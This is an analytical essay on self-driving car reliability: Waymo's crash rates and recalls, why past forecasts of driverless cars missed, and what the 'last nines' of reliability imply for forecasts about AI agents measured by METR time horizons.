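In the IIHS data, human drivers in the same areas were involved in one fatal crash every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be involved in roughly six fatal crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death. Even if all three were fatal, that is half the human number. But a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time, so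 the evidence suggests fewer deaths but doesn't establish it. Waymo also leaves out possible serious crashes for which it couldn't get a police report in time.

The injury record gives some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so those crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to be fatal for it to have as many deaths. The reduction is even larger for serious-injury crashes, which suggests that Waymo's crashes are milder than those of human drivers.

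In another study, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but not whether it would cause other kinds.

All of these crash rates are for surface streets. A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, so a mistake on a freeway is much more likely to kill. A low death rate on surface streets wouldn't show that the same software is safe on freeways. Waymo's freeway record has been poor in one important respect.

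### School buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

When Waymo recalls its cars, it usually updates their software and reports the defect to NHTSA. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles over how they responded to school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. By the time of the recall, the cars already had an update that was supposed to fix this. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

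A per-mile rate can hide a failure like this one. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in ten, it makes that mistake once every 100,000 miles. It is then 99.999 percent reliable per mile but only 90 percent reliable per bus, which is the rate parents care about.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered impassable flooding on a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow down for standing water and then drive into it, NHTSA (2026) wrote in its letter to the company. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

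Also in May, Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami after its cars entered freeway construction zones. CBS News interviewed a passenger whose car drove through one while police pursued it. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the risk as driving "at speed" where collisions are more likely.

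Waymo returned to freeways in July, but the fix wasn't enough. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. Later that month it announced two more recalls, one over how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes and one over how they respond to police hand signals. Each covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 20 November the company was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

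Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the injury statistics. The fixes for school buses and construction zones are more worrying than the original mistakes, because both fixes started from real failures on the road, yet violations continued.

Crash totals are less informative than crash rates. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). But an analysis for the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were very safe. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while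 its crash rate per mile fell.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

The cars in a driverless fleet share software, maps and remote staff, so one cause can stop many of them at once, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes independently. In December 2025 Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut, and CBS News lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks as another problem.

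In one hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given time, independently of the rest. In a second fleet of the same size, all the cars get stuck together for one hour in every 1,000. Both fleets average one stuck car at a time, and if every stop lasts an hour, they have the same number of stops per mile. But the chance that more than ten cars are stuck at once is about one in 100 million for the first fleet and one in 1,000 for the second. A thousand cars stuck in one evening can block fire engines across a city, whereas ten scattered over a year are a nuisance.

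Remote assistance can make this worse if the company has only enough staff for an ordinary day. If each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help once an hour, about 17 workers are busy on average, and a staff of 30 would rarely keep a car waiting. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car needs a minute of help every two minutes, the company needs 500 workers. With only 30, most cars wait, and waiting cars block the ones behind them.

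Shared faults also weaken the statistics. Waymo calculates the uncertainty in its crash rates as if each crash were independent. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but three cars driving into the same construction zone are closer to one failure than to three. A faulty update would also reach every car at about the same time. Useful measures for a city would include the largest number of cars stuck at once and how long it took to clear them. California's new rules address the problem by letting officials declare an emergency zone, which driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

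### Waymo, Tesla and the Chinese services

Waymo served 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Its passengers normally ride with no staff on board.

Tesla's Austin service began with an employee on board. The company has since launched the Cybercab there, a car designed as a driverless taxi. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation one day later. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all say their technology is safer than human drivers, but only Waymo published enough driverless mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. Neither the Cybercab's launch nor an investigation opened so soon afterward is evidence of how often it crashes.

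Waymo's record can't represent the whole industry's, as a comparison with Cruise shows. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's driverless cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of their reportable crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo's. They had no mileage data for Cruise, so they couldn't compare the two companies' crash rates.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run the best-known Chinese services. In 2022, Baidu began charging for rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with no staff in the car. To rank these companies against Waymo, researchers would need driverless mileage and crash counts that use the same definitions and come from comparable traffic.

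Singapore has started to publish data of this kind, including data on WeRide. Passenger vehicles from several operators gave 35,600 rides over 189,300 kilometres in the first nine months of 2026 without an accident, according to The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026). WeRide's share was only 3,500 kilometres. Singapore counts an accident only if someone is hurt or killed, and human-operated vehicles there have 0.37 such accidents per million kilometres. At that rate, vehicles would have a 93 percent chance of covering 189,300 kilometres without one. The programme also uses safety operators, so its record doesn't show how the vehicles would do without them.

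### Can better AI skip the slow part?

In August 2026 Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that better AI alone is no shortcut to safe driverless cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* covers the disagreement between Waymo and its rivals. Waymo started with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi want to go further, with a single end-to-end network. They say such a network can reason much as people do. Some of Waymo's rivals also say detailed maps are unnecessary, and Tesla relies on cameras alone.

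If they are right, a newcomer could enter a city without mapping it first and could buy cheaper cars. It might also need far fewer examples of rare events. Thirumalai replies that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake. Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". It also found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any one removed.

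Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since its lead rests on the methods it recommends. Its own difficulties also partly support its rivals' case. A map made in advance can't show lanes that a road crew closed an hour ago, and a car can't interpret an officer's hand signal just by having more sensors. Those problems need the kind of understanding that the newer companies promise. But if Koopman is right to suspect that end-to-end learning contributed to the school bus failures, relying on it more could make known faults harder to fix.

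Waymo ran its tests of end-to-end systems itself, and its rivals have not published driverless crash rates that could confirm or contradict the results. A rival could get useful evidence on injuries fairly quickly. If it drove 800,000 driverless miles on comparable streets without an injury crash, it would show with 95 percent confidence that its injury crash rate was below the benchmark Waymo uses for human drivers. It would need about 4.5 million such miles to show that it was at least as good as Waymo's current rate.

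## Why did well-informed people misjudge it?

Ignorance of how hard the last nines are can't explain the failed forecasts. On 16 December 2015, Tesla wrote in *Correction to article* that getting a machine learning system to be 99 percent correct is "relatively easy", but getting it to 99.9999 percent, where it needs to be, is "vastly more difficult". Five days later, Fortune published Musk's forecast of complete autonomy in about two years.

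Tesla was replying to a magazine profile of George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month. Hotz had called the technology of Tesla's supplier Mobileye "absurd", and Mobileye's shares fell 7 percent that day, according to Korosec (2015), in *Tesla*. Tesla argued that a lone hacker might produce a demo on a known stretch of road, as Tesla had done two years earlier, but that a product then needed enormous resources to debug over millions of miles of different roads. Musk told Korosec that the job would take "thousands of people for two years", not one guy three months.

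So Musk knew that the later nines took far more work, but assumed that a big company could do it quickly by hiring. His estimate of the labour wasn't absurd, since two thousand people working for two years is 4,000 person-years, more than twice what Dolgov's 1 percent rule implies for Waymo. But if rare faults have to appear on the road before anyone can fix them, extra engineers can't replace the miles of driving needed to find them.

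Going from 99 to 99.9999 percent adds four nines, so a two-year forecast requires one every six months. Karpathy remembers Tesla adding two or three nines in five years. At that pace, four nines would take from 2015 until between 2022 and 2025. At METR's estimate of five and a half years per nine, they would take until 2037. Neither figure existed in 2015, but Musk gave Fortune no rate of his own. He said Tesla had all the pieces and only had to refine them.

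### Demonstrations and early gains

The economist John Quiggin is a useful test case because he was not selling self-driving cars. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a post signed John Q, he explains why he had been far too optimistic. He had long argued that transport technology was stagnating while computing advanced rapidly, and successful trials in the desert persuaded him that the advances in computing had finally reached transport. He writes that the trials had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admits to wishful thinking, since he never liked driving and was approaching the age at which a driverless car would be most useful to him. Many commenters had told him he was wrong, but he tends to defend a position once he has taken it.

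*What happened to self driving cars* (Computational Complexity, 2021), by a computer scientist who had expected the cars to be commonplace by 2020, describes what such trials leave out. Drivers and pedestrians silently negotiate who goes first, which is hard for a machine to copy, and if a car always stops for people, some will step in front of it. These are recollections, and people may remember their reasons as neater than they were. But they match Karpathy's account of his perfect ride in Palo Alto, so trust in demonstrations probably did mislead outsiders. It doesn't explain Musk's misjudgment well, because he was telling reporters how little a demo proves.

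Forecasters in 2015 can't have been extrapolating from Waymo's fourfold gain in miles per disengagement, because it became public only after that year. Musk's own account is better evidence. In 2022 he spoke of "so many false dawns", according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's TED Talk* (2022). In the interview transcribed in Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies*, he compared progress to a series of log curves. Each curve rises in a fairly straight line and then flattens, and the team sees that its approach had a ceiling only after the curve flattens.

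A simple model shows why the ceiling is hard to see in advance. Suppose most of a car's failures have causes that the current design can fix, and these fall tenfold every year. One failure every 10,000 miles has a cause that the design can't handle at all. After $t$ years the failure rate per mile is

$$\lambda(t) = 0.01 \times 10^{-t} + 0.0001$$

The car starts at one failure every 99 miles and improves to one every 909 miles after a year, a ninefold gain. Over the next three years, the distance between failures rises to 5,000 miles, then 9,100, then 9,900. Someone who projected the first year's gain would expect about 700,000 miles after four years. If the engineers then switch to a better design, a new curve starts and looks just as promising.

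Musk published no failure rates that would confirm this account, and understanding the pattern didn't improve his forecasts. According to Torque News' *An Epic Conversation With Elon Musk, TED2022*, he said in the same interview that he was confident of solving the problem that year, and he defined solving it as having fewer accidents than the average human. That June, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, he called self-driving "way harder than I originally thought" and again said Tesla could manage it that year.

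### A target without a unit

In 2015 Musk told Fortune that the target was to make an accident less likely than with a person driving. He didn't say which accidents, though the human rates for police-reported and fatal crashes are more than two nines apart. Tesla didn't give a unit for its 99.9999 percent figure either. If it was per mile, it meant one failure every million miles, which is between the human rates for police-reported and injury crashes. But Tesla's example was a vision system that mistakes a dog for a potted plant, which suggests a rate per image. For a car that checks ten images a second at 70 miles per hour, one error in a million images is one every 1,900 miles, which is 2.7 nines less reliable than one every million miles.

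Anyone could have looked up the human crash rates. Shladover, the Berkeley engineer, published them in June 2016 in Scientific American's *What "Self-Driving" Cars Will Really Look Like*. From 2011 crash statistics, he calculated one fatal crash every 3.3 million hours of driving and one injury crash every 64,000 hours, and said an automated car must do at least as well. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one fatal crash every 99 million miles and one injury crash every 1.9 million miles. Without this target, forecasts didn't show how far the cars had to go. Including it wouldn't have been enough to predict a date, though, because that also depends on how safe the cars already were and how fast they were improving.

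### What "Level 4" meant

The terms in these forecasts were as imprecise as the numbers. Strether (2016) pointed out that two official scales were in use, NHTSA's from 0 to 4 and SAE's from 0 to 5, so a reader who saw "level 4" couldn't know which one the writer meant. Musk meant the top level of NHTSA's scale, at which a car handles the entire trip. On SAE's scale, a self-driving taxi confined to one suburb is also Level 4. A sound forecast about such taxis could therefore seem to support Musk's forecast about cars that drive themselves on every road.

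Shladover blamed marketers for wording their publicity so that it could be interpreted in many ways, and journalists for choosing the most exciting interpretation. He himself used to tell people that fully automated cars wouldn't be feasible until after 2040, but people began quoting him as saying they would arrive in 2040, and the confusion lasted for years. The 2021 Computational Complexity post says that cars on highways are already basically self-driving, but most owners had driver assistance at the time.

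Loose language explains the public's mistake better than the industry's. Musk had specified any road in any weather, and he was still wrong.

### Who gained from an early date?

Claims about self-driving moved share prices in 2015. Mobileye was worth about $8.6 billion, so its 7 percent fall erased nearly $700 million in a day, though a short seller had also attacked the stock. By 2025 the sums were much larger. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an analysis of RBC Capital's price target for Tesla, which attributed $181 a share, or 59 percent, to robotaxis and another $53 to driver assistance software. Together these make up about three quarters of the target and depend on revenue 10 to 15 years away. These figures are better evidence of why a company would keep making promises about self-driving than of why it started.

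Customers also paid for the promise of self-driving. Tesla's "Full Self Driving" software cost $15,000 by January 2023 (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). Brooks later wrote that many buyers paid because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis, and that he "got suckered" himself when he made his predictions.

Companies can also set early dates to push staff. Musk said in the 2022 interview that he sets the most aggressive internal timelines he can, because work almost never finishes ahead of schedule. A date chosen that way is close to the earliest possible one, so an outsider who treats it as the most likely date will nearly always be disappointed.

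If incentives were the main cause, people without them should have made better forecasts. Some did, such as the engineers who thought Christiano's bet was crazy. Kalanick, who had a reason to give a late date, also did better. But Quiggin, Christiano and the Metaculus users who gave fully autonomous cars a 35 percent chance by 2018 were also too optimistic, and they had nothing to sell. They may have absorbed the optimism of people who had something to sell.

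The same incentives produced at least one accurate forecast. In 2014 Musk said Tesla would sell about half a million cars in 2020. People scoffed, but it sold almost exactly that many. Tesla already knew how to build cars and could count how many left the factory, but it didn't know how to build self-driving software, and the public couldn't measure how close it was. Incentives probably distort forecasts most when progress is that hard to check.

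### Projects that take longer than planned

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. It comes from imagining the steps of the plan instead of looking up how long such work usually takes.

When Brooks published his predictions in January 2018, he gave two examples of delays in other fields. In April 2011 SpaceX expected to fly its new Falcon Heavy rocket in 2013, but it had still not flown by the end of 2017. Engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996. In 2010 the target for moving all traffic to it was 2012, but by the end of 2017 it carried only between 2 and 20 percent, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks says his own methods would have predicted full adoption by about 2010. General Motors had a similar delay with a vehicle without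 a steering wheel. In 2018 it sought approval for the vehicle to enter service in 2019, but by September 2022 production was not due to start until spring 2023.

Engineers can be overconfident about failure rates as well as dates. According to Fast Company (2024), NASA officially predicted one failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, although it had strong evidence against that figure. It later lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a reliability of 1.8 nines per launch instead of the predicted five.

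Falcon Heavy took about 3.4 times as long as planned. The same overrun would move Musk's predicted date from the end of 2017 to late 2022, which is still too early. Google's overrun was much smaller. Its team aimed for four and a half years and took about five and a half, if the Phoenix taxi service counts as success. Ordinary delays can therefore explain Google's miss but not Tesla's. Brooks chose projects that ran late, so his examples show how large an overrun can be but not how large it usually is.

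Psychologists have found that warnings rarely make people widen their estimated ranges enough, though asking them for one reason their answer might be wrong does help. Musk gave Fortune several such reasons, citing winter, rain, dust and billions of corner cases, but his estimate for the technology was still "approximately two years".

### Two crashes, less money and slow regulators

The Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, three months after Musk's deadline, so the crash can't explain why he missed it. It could have contributed to the missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021, but Waymo's test mileage in California more than tripled in the reporting year that included the crash. Other companies may have kept their safety drivers longer because of the death, which would not be visible in mileage figures.

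The Cruise crash of October 2023 happened after nearly all the famous forecast dates had passed. It ended one of the two largest American services, and Brooks puts Zoox, the next in line, about four years behind where Cruise had been. That loss probably slowed the spread to new cities. It was partly due to a reliability failure, because a pedestrian knocked into the road by another car is the sort of rare event a system must handle to reach the last nines. Cruise's lack of candour afterwards was a separate failure.

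Funding also fell only after the 2020 deadlines had passed. In 2020, Waymo alone raised $3 billion and Amazon paid $1.3 billion for Zoox. Venture investment in autonomous vehicle startups was down to $958 million in the second quarter of 2022, according to Carrier Management. The decline left fewer companies competing, but investors had started to doubt when the business would make a profit, partly because the cars weren't ready.

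Regulation is a more plausible cause of the delays. In December 2015 California's draft rules prohibited driverless cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, which Google was building. Musk agreed with the ban for the time being, because the data didn't yet support such cars. Arizona required less of companies, at least in reporting, yet Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public there until October 2020, though it had cars with nobody inside by the end of 2017. Regulation seems to matter more once the cars work. California took seven months in 2026 to approve Waymo's passenger safety plan, and in London three companies were waiting for permission that summer. The pandemic may also have caused some delay, as Waymo's California test mileage fell by more than half in 2020.

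### Cars that cost too much

In his 2021 article in Scientific American, Shladover expected sensors and computing to stay expensive for the foreseeable future. That is a much bigger obstacle for private cars than for taxis, because taxis are driven for many more hours. Suppose the equipment adds $100,000 to the price of a car that lasts five years. For a taxi that works 15 hours a day, or about 27,000 hours in total, the equipment costs less than $4 an hour. For a private car driven an hour and a half a day, it costs about $37 an hour.

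Staff are the other lasting cost. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2022 that he didn't know why he would ever want to remove remote human help, which his cars used less than 1 percent of the time. At 1 percent, one worker could serve 100 cars on average, but not during a power cut, when many cars may need help at once. Brooks also counts the people who are paid about $20 to visit a stuck Waymo and, for example, close a door that a passenger left open, which a human taxi driver would do at no extra cost.

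Much of this spending buys reliability that the software lacks on its own, so cost and the last nines aren't separate causes. Allowing for that overlap, the last nines explain nearly all of Tesla's delay, which will reach nine years at the end of 2026. Tesla already builds the cars and sells the software, and it could fairly blame regulators only if it had shown them a car that met Musk's own standard. For driverless taxis, the last nines probably explain most of the wait until 2020 and perhaps half of the slow spread afterwards. That half is a rough estimate, and it would be higher if extra sensors and remote staff counted as part of the reliability problem. No company has published the data needed to separate the two causes.

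### Where the pessimists went wrong

Shladover's 2016 article shows how a careful sceptic could misjudge driverless taxis. His date of 2075 was for a car that can drive in every situation, and he expected driverless operation in restricted places within ten years. He listed parking garages, campuses, separate bus and truck lanes, and freeways, where he thought the systems would be most widespread, but he didn't list taxis on ordinary city streets.

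He seems to have underrated how much a car gains from being able to stop. On slow streets, many failures cause only a delay because the car can stop. Alex Harvey of the grocery technology company Ocado told Reuters that a vehicle that runs into trouble at 30 miles per hour can brake hard and request help, "but you can't play that game on a motorway". Freeways look easier because they have no pedestrians or left turns across traffic, but Waymo reached California's freeways years after its city streets, and then lost access to them.

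Shladover also argued that engineers couldn't build as much redundancy into cars as into aircraft, because a car must be affordable to the public. That is true of a private car, but a taxi company can afford spare sensors. By 2021 he made the case for fleets himself.

Brooks made a different mistake. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would start in parts of certain cities, without needing to cover every road, but he expected cities to ban human-driven cars from some areas and lanes. Waymo's cars instead share ordinary streets with human drivers, which is one reason his predicted date for flexible pick-up in a major city was eight years too late.

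Later pessimists expected the slow progress of earlier years to continue. The Conversation's *Why we still don't have self-driving cars on the roads in 2021* (2021) said the promises of a decade earlier had turned out to be wrong. That was fair about the promised dates but didn't help predict the next five years. In 2022 Koosha Kaveh, whose company supervised cars remotely, predicted that they wouldn't be 100 percent autonomous "even decades from now". He may well be right, but Waymo has grown without meeting that standard.

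Brooks took a similar risk when he scored his 50-city prediction early. He assumed Waymo would double its number of cities, but by November 2026 it had tripled them to 15. Another tripling would bring it to 45 by late 2027. His prediction will probably hold, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

### What a careful forecaster could have said in 2015

Delphi's car drove across the United States that spring with two reported interventions. Read generously, that put the best prototypes at about three nines of reliability per mile, while human drivers have 6.3 for injury crashes. The gap was 3.3 nines if every intervention prevented an injury, 2.3 if one in ten did, and 1.3 if one in a hundred did.

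Nobody knew how long it would take to add each nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Musk's forecast required one every six months. Past demonstrations suggested slower progress. The German car of 1995 averaged at most 100 miles between interruptions, and Delphi's car twenty years later averaged about 1,700, a gain of at least 1.2 nines on much smaller budgets. The table starts from December 2015 and gives the date at which a car would match human drivers on injury crashes.

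| Nines still needed | Six months per nine | Two years per nine | Five years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 |
| 2.3 | 2017 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 3.3 | 2017 | 2022 | 2032 |

The middle of the table is close to the date Waymo opened its service near Phoenix, but that is partly luck, and hindsight makes it easy to pick the right column. The wide range of dates better reflects the public evidence of 2015. From that evidence, a forecaster could have given about even odds of a driverless taxi in an easy part of one city by the early 2020s, with a real chance of it arriving as early as 2017 or as late as the 2030s.

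At least one forecaster publicly gave a late date. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (Brad Ideas, 2026), the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton recalls telling a London audience in 2013 that robotaxis would arrive there on 22 June 2026. The exact day was a joke, though he says he based it on his real predictions. He is also judging his own forecast, using a service that was still waiting for approval.

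A careful forecaster would have given a much later date for a private car that could drive itself on any road, and a very low chance of it arriving by 2017 or 2020. Such a car needs the same reliability in snow, on mountain roads and in towns where nobody had tested, and it can't depend on $100,000 of equipment. The forecaster could also have confidently predicted that no test fleet would show by 2020 that its cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers do, because the death rate, which was already public, meant the test would take hundreds of millions of miles.

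The forecaster could have said in advance that the forecast would change most if a company took the safety driver out of its cars on public roads. Waymo did this in late 2017, which would have been a good reason to predict an earlier date for taxis but almost no reason to change the date for private cars.

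## What does this history tell us about forecasts for other AI systems?

Some researchers expect AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, to repeat the history of self-driving cars. They think an agent that completes most of its tasks is about where Google's cars were in 2015, and is still years away from being safe to leave unsupervised.

### The case for expecting delays

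Karpathy bases the argument on his years at Tesla. He told Patel that the gap between demo and product is large wherever failure does great harm. He counts production software among these cases because one mistake could leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers. He also thinks software may be harder than driving, which is only one of thousands of things people do.

Patel compared driving with coding in the same interview. He said a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years. At 30 miles per hour, driving that far takes about 13,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. A coding agent held to the same standard would have to do as much work as a person does in that time without a serious error, though it would finish much faster.

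Karpathy expects agents to take about a decade. But Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy means something like an employee or intern a company would hire. Such an agent is closer to a car that can drive on any road than to a taxi confined to part of one city. A narrower agent could arrive much sooner without proving Karpathy wrong.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI agents have improved much faster in capability than in reliability. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Human drivers are slightly above that range, completing ten-mile trips without an injury crash about 99.9995 percent of the time (5.3 nines). Like Karpathy,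 the three researchers expect each nine to be about as hard as the last.

Narayanan attributes the delay to a problem like that of rare road events. He said agents will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). That takes time, and people may not want an agent to practise on them.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, draws five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She says that programmers' errors replace drivers' errors, that AI fails in unpredictable ways, that it handles uncertainty badly, that models go out of date, and that failures can affect a whole system, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and caused a traffic jam. She also describes a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software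 estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. She argues for regulation and doesn't forecast any dates, so her lessons support caution about deployment more than a particular timeline.

### From 50 percent to 99.9 percent

METR's best-known measure of agents is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert it to other success rates. If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The task length it completes with probability $p$ is then $t_p = -\ln p/\lambda$, so

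$$\frac{t_p}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The table applies this to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. The last two columns show how long it would take the agent to reach the higher success rate on 12-hour tasks if its horizons doubled every seven months or every four months.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length | Wait, doubling every 7 months | Wait, doubling every 4 months |
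|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours | 11 months | 7 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 99.99% | 1/6,931 | 6 seconds | 7.4 years | 4.3 years |

An AI agent that completes half of its day-long tasks may be years away from completing 99.9 percent of them, even if progress never slows.

### What METR has measured

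The measured gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is wider than this formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Both horizons doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' results by up to 20 percent. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply that this model's 80 percent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If the failure rate were constant, the 80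 percent horizon would be 3.9 hours.

METR fits a logistic curve instead of assuming a constant rate. If $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that $\beta$ is about 0.59. Extending the curve to 99.9 percent reliability gives a horizon of 0.4 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives one minute. These estimates differ by a factor of 160, and METR has not measured the horizon at that reliability.

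The curve is shallow partly because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR refitted it as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell to nine hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to more than two hours, which narrowed the gap between them from a factor of ten to less than five. Some of these failures may come from faulty tasks. But real failures on easy tasks matter a great deal to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, just as a self-driving car's failures around school buses matter more than its performance on an average mile.

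METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are estimated. Results also depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. Leaving out the public ones cuts Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

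METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more short tasks. By the $3/n$ rule used for cars, an agent that passed all 228 tasks once would show only that its failure rate was below 1.3 percent. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it has measured, but nobody has tested this.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

An agent can have a wide gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons even if its failure rate is constant on each task. Suppose an agent fails once every 100 hours of human working time on familiar tasks and once an hour on unfamiliar ones, and gets equal numbers of each. Across all these tasks, its 50 percent horizon is 3.4 hours and its 80 percent horizon is half an hour, about a seventh as long. Its 99.9 percent horizon is seven seconds. If its owner gave it only familiar tasks, the 99.9 percent horizon would rise to six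 minutes, with no change to the agent. Waymo gained reliability in much the same way by choosing where its cars drive.

Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if no task's failure rate falls. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are more informative. If each task had a constant failure rate, and the mix of rates were the same at every task length, the 50 percent horizon for four successes in a row would be four times shorter than the horizon for one success. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

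Failures may therefore become more likely as a task goes on, or longer tasks may be harder for agents than the extra human time suggests. Zhao's own tests found no evidence of falling failure rates, but they rest on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Forecasters don't yet have a well-tested formula for converting a 50 percent horizon into a 99.9 percent one.

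### Does reliability rise as fast as average scores?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

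The agents' average accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse when instructions were reworded, and an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, which counts against Cummings's claim that such models can't judge their own estimates. But on the general tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some recent models were worse. This makes it hard for an owner to give an agent only the tasks it can handle.

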